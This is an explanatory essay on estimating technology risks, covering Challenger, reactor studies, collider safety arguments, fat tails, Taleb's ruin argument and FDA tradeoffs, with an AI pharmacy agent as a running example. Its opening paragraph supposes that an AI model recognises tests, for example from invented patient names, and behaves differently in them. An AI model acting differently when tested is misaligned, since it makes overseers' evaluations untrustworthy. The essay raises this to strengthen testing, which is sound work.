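An AI model may also recognise a test, perhaps from invented patient names or a missing date, and behave differently in it. A million test cases without an error would then put an upper bound on the error rate in tests but not in real use. Testers can make this less likely by using real prescriptions and mixing the tests with ordinary work, but they can't easily be sure that the model hasn't recognised the tests.

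Near misses can give a warning before the first disaster. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The 24 flights before it were weak evidence of safety, because they were consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12%. There were also signs of danger during those flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber rings that sealed joints in the boosters. Officials claimed a safety factor of three, reasoning that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman answered that the design didn't allow for erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. The pharmacy chain could likewise count wrong approvals that happened to do no harm, which are probably much more common than harmful ones.

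### Combining the ways a system can fail

Severe reactor accidents have been too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting, so engineers break an accident into steps. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work backwards to the events that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from a first fault and work forwards. If an accident requires two independent events, they multiply the probabilities. If either event is enough, they add them, which is accurate when both probabilities are small.

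Hansson imagines an accident that happens if a tank's two safety valves both fail. Each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident is 1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000. If the tank can also burst because of a crack, with a probability of 1/100,000, the total rises to 1.4 in 100,000, or about 1 in 71,000. An analyst who forgot about cracks would underestimate the risk by a factor of 3.5.

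The bigger problem in this example is assuming that the valves fail independently. Hansson points out that poor maintenance or extreme heat could disable both. If one valve failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that affects both valves, the probability that both fail rises to about 1 in 4,900, roughly fifty times the first figure. An analyst who knows only how often each valve fails can conclude only that the probability of both failing is between zero and 1 in 500. A company that uses one AI model to check another should be careful about multiplying their error rates, because models trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes.

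Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, checked the accuracy of such calculations. They estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have given. They also examined the American reactor study that Kaplan and Garrick defended, which predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By 2014 there had been three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, four times the predicted rate. Two came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

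According to Benjamin and colleagues, only the Fukushima accident came from a risk that the study had included. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl involved inadequate instruments and human errors that the analysts had left out. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so the analysts may have been roughly right about the risks they included. But three accidents are a small sample, and the prediction was for American reactors, where only one of the three occurred.

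These comparisons give a rough estimate of the risk from the "other" scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick proposed including. The multiplier seems to depend on how new the system is. For the early Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the known risk. For the American Delta, the two risks were almost equal, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. An AI agent that does a new kind of work is probably more like the early Soyuz, but nobody has the data to estimate its multiplier.

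### Asking experts

When there is no useful record and nobody understands the system well enough to draw a fault tree, analysts ask experts for probabilities, and the experts can disagree enormously. For failure of the Shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management again claimed 1 in 100,000. Hansson adds that people tend to be too confident in their own probability estimates, although nobody knows how much this distorts risk analysis.

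Structured elicitation aims to get better estimates from the same experts. In one version, the IDEA protocol, each expert studies the evidence and writes down an estimate alone. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates individually, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, cite research in which this procedure improved accuracy. They also note that the American nuclear regulator uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. For many AI risks, though, there are no past outcomes to check the experts' estimates against.

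Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, used the protocol to estimate how much a language model would help criminals create malware. They based the questions on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that lists the fastest human team's time for each. They picked five puzzles whose fastest times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware using a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Professional forecasters supplied the starting point, a 25% probability for a group without a model.

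The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were asked.

Creating malware was also only one step in an attack. The expected damage per year is the number of criminal groups, times the attacks each group makes, times the probability of success at each of three steps, times the damage from a successful attack. If nothing else changes, raising the probability of success at one step from 25% to 30–35% increases the expected damage by 20–40%, and raising it to 40–65% increases the damage by 60–160%. But the other factors could also change, for example if a model allows more people to attempt such attacks.

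### Models of whole attacks

Later in 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to cover the other factors too in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, and for each they first estimated the yearly economic damage with little or no use of AI. They then used an AI model's scores on Cybench and a second benchmark to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. Each estimate was a range. They combined the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how widely the totals vary.

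The AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases. The estimates rose significantly further for AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. No single one of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all the attacks.

Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine models. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI. For the other models, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. Where the researchers could compare the two, the simulated experts predicted less total damage and gave narrower ranges. The narrower ranges aren't evidence of greater knowledge,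 and they could make the final figures look more certain than they are.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they publish them so that other experts can find the particular estimates they disagree with. This seems a good reason, since it is hard to correct an assessment that only calls a risk "limited", as the Utah officials did.

### When the argument behind the number is wrong

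Experts sometimes give probabilities far too small to check by counting how often the event happens. Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, or "strange matter" that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰.

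Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such numbers at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the chance of a serious flaw in the report is 1 in 1,000, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000 as well. Then

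P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would be about the same even if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Calculation errors are common too. In the article with the two valves, Hansson multiplies 1/500 by 1/500 and gets 1/25,000 instead of 1/250,000.

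The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York drew on a calculation that put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

The safety case had a gap, because it relied on the Earth having survived similar collisions with particles from space. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than 10⁻¹² per year, an even smaller upper limit than before.

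Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise than lower a probability estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since dropping it is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it. Hansson makes a similar point about the second bridge to Denmark.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is the most doubtful number in the formula. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest to estimate, and their 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If it were one in a billion, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Their paper therefore gives a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate that rests on one argument, but it doesn't provide a number to replace it.

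A better remedy is to find separate arguments for the same conclusion. Giddings and Mangano gave three for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. They first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and then black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed the Earth. If they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a million. As with the valves, a shared mistake would make that figure far too low.

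### Choosing a number, a range or neither

A single figure is reasonable when it comes from a long record of the same system doing the same work, like the pharmacists' 20 errors a year. For the agent after 30,000 error-free tests, the chain should report a range, including the upper bound, and the test conditions. If a figure is an expert estimate, readers need to know that and how much the experts disagreed.

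A wide range can still be enough for a decision, as it may be for the agent with a pharmacist's review. If the range includes the break-even point, the managers know that further testing has to show whether the true figure is above or below it. If the range for a possible disaster runs from one in a billion to one in ten, its midpoint is little more than a guess, and people may repeat it as if someone had measured it. It is then better to give no single number and to decide on other grounds, such as how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could undo it.

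## Weighing how bad the harm could be

A one-in-a-million chance is too small to worry about if the harm is a misprinted label. If the harm is an accident that would kill ten million people, the same chance amounts to ten expected deaths. Whether a probability is low enough to ignore therefore depends on how severe the harm would be and what responding would require.

### Price's principle and the cost of error

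Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. In terms of expected value, the precaution is worth taking when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $100 million, the probability must exceed 1 in 100. If the loss would be $10 billion, the threshold is 1 in 10,000.

Huw Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" expresses this idea. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature*, in which the editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today, and called warnings of existential risk fearmongering. Price replies that some of the field's leading scientists had given those warnings, and that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss them with enough certainty. He argues that someone who wants to set aside a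 warning of extinction must be extremely sure it is mistaken, while the person who gives it only has to show that the danger isn't negligible. He doesn't claim that the warnings themselves are correct.

Price relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that the evidence people demand should depend on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Emergency room doctors treat many healthy patients as possible heart attack cases because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty to consider the consequences of error. Reporting only probabilities would not remove that duty, because scientists would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough to report one.

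The same calculation shows how Price's principle can justify investigating a technology without justifying refusing it. Suppose someone warns that a technology could cause a $10 billion loss. An investigation would cost $1 million and, if the danger is real, would have a 50% chance of preventing the loss. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 5,000. Refusing the technology would certainly prevent the loss but would give up $1 billion in benefits, so refusing is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 10. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, a government should investigate the technology but not refuse it.

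Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species. But people accept the risk of flying partly because flying is useful, and Price's comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. It is also unclear what would correspond to a single flight in the case of AI.

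Discussing one danger can also draw attention away from others. The editors feared that talk of doomsday would distract people from present harms. Price answers that good regulation has to deal with both, which seems right when serious researchers have described both in detail.

### Many failures from one cause

An average doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each use software with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, for an average of ten failures a year. If the failures are independent, more than 20 pharmacies have one in fewer than one year in 500. If all the pharmacies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that disables them all, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 fail at once in one year out of 100.

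Correlated failures like these are worse when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. If one pharmacy closes for a week, its patients can go to the next one, but if they all close, patients have nowhere to go. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare this to falling, since a ten-metre fall injures a person more than ten times as badly as a one-metre fall. They cite the 19th-century potato famine as an example of the danger of relying on a single crop. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis, which followed two decades of stable figures, when it was not apparent how far one firm's failure could spread to others.

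Clustering doesn't make every harm worse. Each patient's chance of losing their pharmacy is 1% a year whether the failures are clustered or scattered. When a thousand pharmacies fail together, people notice and are likely to find the cause, while scattered harms can go on for years without anyone connecting them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Deaths are irreversible, but the people in charge can often prevent further deaths by withdrawing the technology. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of saving ten lives a year for ten years, and a 10% chance of causing 50 deaths a year instead. Either a year-long study or a year of use would show which is true. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over the ten years.

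| Invented example | Withdrawal is possible | Withdrawal is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 85 | 40 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 81 | 81 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

If the technology can be withdrawn, deploying now is slightly better than waiting, because a harmful technology would kill 50 people before it was withdrawn and the study would delay a useful one. If it can't be withdrawn, a harmful technology would kill 500 people, and waiting is much better. Never deploying is the worst option in both columns, so in this example irreversibility is a reason to wait but not to refuse permanently.

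The case for waiting also depends on how informative the study is. If it provides no new information and the technology goes into use anyway, the irreversible deployment is expected to save 36 lives after a year's delay, compared with 40 without the delay.

### Small risks taken again and again

If each release of a system has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per release, the probability over 70 releases is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. At 1 in 10,000 per release, it takes about 6,900 releases to reach 50%. Taleb and colleagues point out that someone who accepts such a risk as a one-off has the same reason to accept it the next time. A company that approves its releases one by one may never consider the cumulative risk.

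The total risk grows more slowly if the risk per release falls. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each release, the total never reaches 2%. NASA's engineers made the Shuttle much safer over 30 years, though not nearly that quickly. The risk per release can also rise, for example if each new AI model can do more damage than the last.

The formula also assumes that each release carries an independent risk, but sometimes the 1% reflects uncertainty about the technology itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the technology always causes a disaster and a 99% chance that it never does. The first release then shows which is true, and the total risk over 70 releases is still 1%. Most real estimates probably mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

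Taleb and colleagues warn against concluding that something is safe because it hasn't caused a disaster yet, which is like calling a gun harmless because it didn't fire last time. The rule of three supports them, since 70 releases without a disaster would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the chance of disaster per release.

### When the expected loss has no finite value

Some sets of possible losses have no finite expected loss. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 million, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 million, and so on without end, with each loss ten times as large as the previous one and a tenth as likely. Each possible loss adds $1 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each loss were still ten times as large as the previous one but only a twentieth as likely, the losses would add $1 million, $0.5 million, $0.25 million and so on,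 for a total of $2 million.

A distribution has a heavy or "fat" tail when the probability of extreme values falls slowly. Wealth is an example, because a single person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Body weight has a thin tail, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about climate change leads to a similar problem. He called his result the "dismal theorem". It concerns people who have to estimate from limited data how widely their future consumption could vary. If they knew the spread, they could use a bell curve, on which outcomes quickly become very improbable as they get more extreme. Because they have only an estimate, they must allow for the spread being larger than it looks, which gives the distribution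 a fat tail.

Let *x* measure how far consumption falls on a logarithmic scale, so that *x* = 1 leaves people with 37% of what they have now and *x* = 10 leaves them with about 1/22,000. The probability of a fall of size *x* shrinks roughly like *x*⁻ᵐ, where *m* is larger when there is more data. The poorer people are, the more they value one extra unit of consumption, and in Weitzman's model this value grows like e^(*ηx*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. He considers 2 a plausible value for *η*. To find the expected value of an extra unit, the analyst multiplies the two and adds up the results over all possible falls:

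∫ *x*⁻ᵐ e^(*ηx*) d*x* = ∞

With *m* = 10 and *η* = 2, the product is only about 0.05 at *x* = 10, but about 23,000 at *x* = 20. More data would increase *m* and delay this growth, but the exponential would still eventually dominate. So there is no finite limit on how much people should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption.

Weitzman doesn't want anyone to act on the infinity, so he removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on the minimum, which depends on how much the survival of civilisation is worth. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is worth 100 times consumption per person, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. Weitzman thinks nobody knows the right number, and that ignoring the tail means treating a small, unknown probability as zero.

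The main reply comes from another economist, William Nordhaus. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which he considers special assumptions. A society that accepted the second assumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also observes that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, they wouldn't affect the choice of policy, however terrible they were.

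Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events to see whether the best decision stops changing. Suppose officials forbid building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year. If including rarer earthquakes barely changes the distance, they can stop adding them. If the distance grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the tail of rare earthquakes is determining the decision. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found no tail fat enough to trigger the theorem. That is some reassurance about economic disasters, but the historical record could not include a disaster that killed everyone.

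Nordhaus's objection to Weitzman's infinite expected loss is convincing, but Weitzman is right that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes should show that including them wouldn't change the decision.

### Taleb's argument about ruin

Taleb and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than Weitzman. They want to exclude some risks from cost-benefit comparison altogether, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

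1. Some harms stay local and leave survivors who can recover. Others spread through a whole system, such as humanity or life on Earth, and destroy it for good. This is ruin.
2. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined.
3. Ruin lasts forever, so its cost is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it.
4. Evidence of ruin arrives too late to help, so a clean record doesn't show that an action is safe.
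5. So nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of ruin unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and its supporters have the burden of proof.

Such a rule would not stop people from crossing the road, despite a common complaint that it would, because a pedestrian's death is a local harm rather than ruin and doesn't spread to everyone else. Taleb and colleagues allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power because that harm would also stay local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

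The claim that repetition leads to ruin is a reason not to keep taking a risk of ruin forever. It doesn't show that a single deployment, or a series of deployments whose risks fall quickly enough, is wrong.

The weakest premise is that ruin is an infinite loss. The Earth won't stay habitable forever, so even extinction could count as an enormous but finite loss, as when Nick Bostrom compares the years of life that superintelligence might take from people now alive or give them. A benefit could also last as long as the loss, for example if a technology prevented a pandemic that would have killed everyone. If every option has some chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues also apply the premise inconsistently. They say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ isn't worrying, but an infinite loss multiplied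 by 10⁻³⁰ is still infinite.

Even someone who doesn't treat human extinction as infinitely bad could refuse to risk it, perhaps by adopting the maximin rule, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But they would still have to say how probable extinction must be before the rule applies.

Taleb and colleagues are right that nobody can wait for a record of extinctions, but people can look for other evidence, such as near misses, smaller failures, and a mechanism by which the harm could spread. They themselves rely on theory to decide whether a harm could be global.

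Taleb and colleagues also dismiss the benefits of modified crops quickly. They answer the argument that the crops could prevent famine by saying that nobody should play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They add that there are other ways to feed people, and that vitamin supplements can replace "golden rice", which was modified to contain a precursor of vitamin A. This is a good answer if a safer alternative provides the same benefit, but it doesn't help when doing nothing also carries a risk of ruin. They warn that acting against such a threat may create new dangers, and they prefer to stop whatever is causing it, which isn't possible for a threat such as an asteroid.

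People who agree about fat tails can still disagree about particular technologies. Weitzman was much less worried about genetically modified crops than about climate change. He argued that natural selection has already tested countless mutations, and that plants people have altered for their own purposes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues reply that natural selection tests small changes locally, whereas engineers can put the same new gene into crops across the world. To settle this, biologists would still have to estimate how likely the genes are to spread and do damage.

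### Pascal's mugging and opposite catastrophes

A dishonest person can exploit anyone who lets a large enough loss make up for any improbability. In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Suppose he says 10³⁰ people, and his victim puts the chance that he is telling the truth at 10⁻²⁰. The expected harm of refusing is 10¹⁰ deaths, so the victim should apparently pay. The stranger can respond to a lower estimate of that chance by threatening more people.

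One reply is that bigger threats are less believable. They surely are, but for the reply to work, their probability has to fall at least as fast as the number of deaths rises, just as in the list of losses with no finite average. It is hard to see why the probability would always fall that fast.

The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because an eternity in heaven is worth more than anything they give up on Earth. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the standard objection that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers and punishment to everyone else.

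The philosopher Neil Manson makes a similar objection to what he calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough reason to ban it. The ban might cause a catastrophe too, in which case the principle also forbids the ban. For example, a government might ban fossil fuels because they could make the planet uninhabitable, but the ban could conceivably lead to economic collapse, nuclear war and human extinction.

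Manson's objection is decisive if the losses are infinite, because an infinite loss with a probability of 1 in 10 has the same expected value as one with a probability of 1 in a trillion. If the losses are finite, Hansson's test of alternative effects applies, and a warning with a known mechanism and some evidence can outweigh an invented story of the opposite effect. The objection is also weak against people who think the probability of disaster is substantial. Scott Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction may be wrong, but someone who accepts it isn't relying on a tiny probability.

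### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A simple way to deal with the mugger is to ignore any risk below some threshold, such as one in a million. Risk analysts call such risks *de minimis*, and ignoring them would also save analysts a lot of work. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such thresholds have no place in rational decision-making. Any particular number is arbitrary, and one that is reasonable for a risk to a single village may be much too high for a risk to the whole planet.

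Their main argument is a dilemma about where to apply the threshold. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a risk of death just below one in a million. If officials consider each person or small group separately, they will always judge the risk negligible, but about ten people will die. To avoid this, officials would have to apply the threshold to the whole population over time, including the effects of any chemicals introduced later, and nobody can do that calculation.

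Officials can use expected harm even though nobody can calculate it for the whole world at once, because separate estimates can be added together. If 1,000 officials are each responsible for 10,000 people and each records 0.01 expected deaths, the total is ten. If they apply the threshold instead, each records zero, and the total is zero.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If the committee ignores that chance, it has to treat the paints as equally good, although one is clearly safer. A defender could use small risks only to break ties, but that would solve only the paint problem and not the chemical one.

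Other philosophers have tried to save the idea without a probability threshold. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) would let people ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, roughly meaning that they would need a special explanation if they happened. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections to this in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, and Smith has since replied. Abnormality might exclude the mugger's magic powers, but it isn't obviously a safe guide to new technology, where the feared accident may be one nobody has seen before.

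Aven and Seif defend thresholds as useful in practice. Analysts do need some way to decide what to examine first, but they should also check what the threshold leaves out. A company that ignored every risk below 1 in 1,000 per release could be ignoring a harm with a nearly 7% chance of happening at least once over 70 releases.

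## Counting the benefits and the cost of not deploying

Likelihood and severity describe only the harm a technology might cause. The analyst also has to estimate what people would gain from it and what they would suffer without it. Both estimates depend on which baseline the analyst chooses.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the technology, which may differ from the present situation. The pharmacy chain now has 80 serious harms a year, 20 from errors and 60 from delays. Suppose it has already agreed to hire night pharmacists, who would cut the delay harms to 40, but would cancel that plan if it used the agent. The baseline is then 60 harms a year. With the agent and a pharmacist's review, there would be between 37.4 and 77, which is fewer than today but could be more than with the night pharmacists.

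If the chain could hire night pharmacists but has no plans to, hiring them is a separate option and needs its own column in the table. Otherwise an opponent could compare the agent with an ideal pharmacy that nobody intends to run. A supporter could bias the comparison the other way by using the pharmacy's worst year. Both sides of the comparison must also cover the same work. If the agent handles only simple renewals, the chain should compare the agent's error rate with the pharmacists' rate on simple renewals.

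Not deploying therefore has harms of its own. So does waiting, since human drivers keep causing crashes while developers work on a safer driverless car.

### Risks that replace other risks

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied how trying to reduce one danger can create or increase another. They call the first danger the target risk and the second the countervailing risk. They sort these tradeoffs by whether the two risks involve the same kind of harm and whether they fall on the same people. If the pharmacy chain rejects the agent to protect patients from its dosing errors, those errors are the target risk.

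| Graham and Wiener's term | Harm | People | What could happen at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Overworked pharmacists make dosing errors in the same renewals |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The patients run out of medicine while they wait |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Pharmacists rush new prescriptions to keep up, and other patients get wrong doses |
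| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Pharmacists on night shifts crash their cars on the way home |

Graham and Wiener also recommend looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both dangers. The chain could remind patients to request renewals a week earlier, which would shorten the time they spend without medicine and wouldn't add any errors.

Claims about countervailing risks need evidence too, because they are as easy to invent as mere possibilities. Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that analysts look for a regulation's unintended harms and neglect its unintended benefits. For example, a filter installed to remove one pollutant may remove several others as well. Their objection is a reason to look for both unintended harms and unintended benefits, which Graham and Wiener could accept.

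### The regulator's two errors

A drug regulator can make two mistakes. It can approve a drug that harms people, or it can block or delay one that would have helped them. Suppose a drug would save *G* lives if it works and cost *L* lives if it doesn't, and let *q* be the probability that it works. Approval saves lives on average when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or

*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 1,000 and *L* is 100, the regulator should approve the drug when *q* is above about 9%. If *G* is only 10, *q* has to be above about 91%. The standard of proof should therefore be much lower for a drug against a deadly disease with no other treatment than for one against a mild disease.

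Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made a more detailed calculation of this kind in their 2019 paper on the American drug regulator, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* Trials usually allow at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that has no effect. The three calculated that the best limit would be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard much too strict, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it slightly too lax.

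The harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. If a drug injures people, doctors report the cases and journalists can interview the families. If a regulator delays a good drug by two years, patients who die in the meantime die of their disease, and usually nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved. Officials may therefore have a much stronger incentive to avoid the first mistake than the second.

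In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that the FDA's rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 more casualties per decade than other countries' rules did, while its delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. The upper estimate for delay is almost six times the lower one, which shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about drugs that patients didn't get.

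In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet deadlines for reviewing drugs. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that patients' earlier access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took no more than 56,000. But it calculated the gain by converting economic benefits into years of life, not by observing whether patients lived longer. It also left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

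Approving a drug early can also kill people. In 1999 the FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, after a priority review. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2000 a large trial had shown more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, yet the drug stayed on sale for another four years, so a slower review might not have prevented all of these cases.

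Deadlines may make mistakes more likely. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an estimate of the benefits of faster review should also count the harm from rushed decisions, though the finding doesn't show that faster review causes more deaths than it prevents.

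### A vaccine that was better for the old than for the young

In spring 2021 doctors found that AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine could, very rarely, cause dangerous blood clots together with a low platelet count. By March 31, after more than 20 million doses, the British regulator had received 79 reports of such clots, and 19 of the patients had died. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge compared this harm with the intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The table shows the Centre's figures per 100,000 people when infection levels are low, as they were in Britain at the time.

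| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious clots caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for each clot it caused. For people in their twenties, the clots it caused slightly outnumbered the admissions it prevented. An average over all adults would have favoured the vaccine and hidden this difference.

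The result for the young also depended on how many people were infected, because more infection made going without the vaccine more harmful. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent 2.2 admissions at a medium level of infection and 6.9 at a high level, and would cause 1.1 clots at either level.

On April 7, Britain's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 get a different vaccine where one was available. A month later they extended this to people under 40, although the table shows that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people in their thirties even at a low level of infection. By then infections had fallen and Britain had more of the other vaccines. For someone who could get another vaccine soon, the alternative was now a short wait for that vaccine rather than going unvaccinated. In a country without other vaccines, the same risk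 of clots might have been worth taking.

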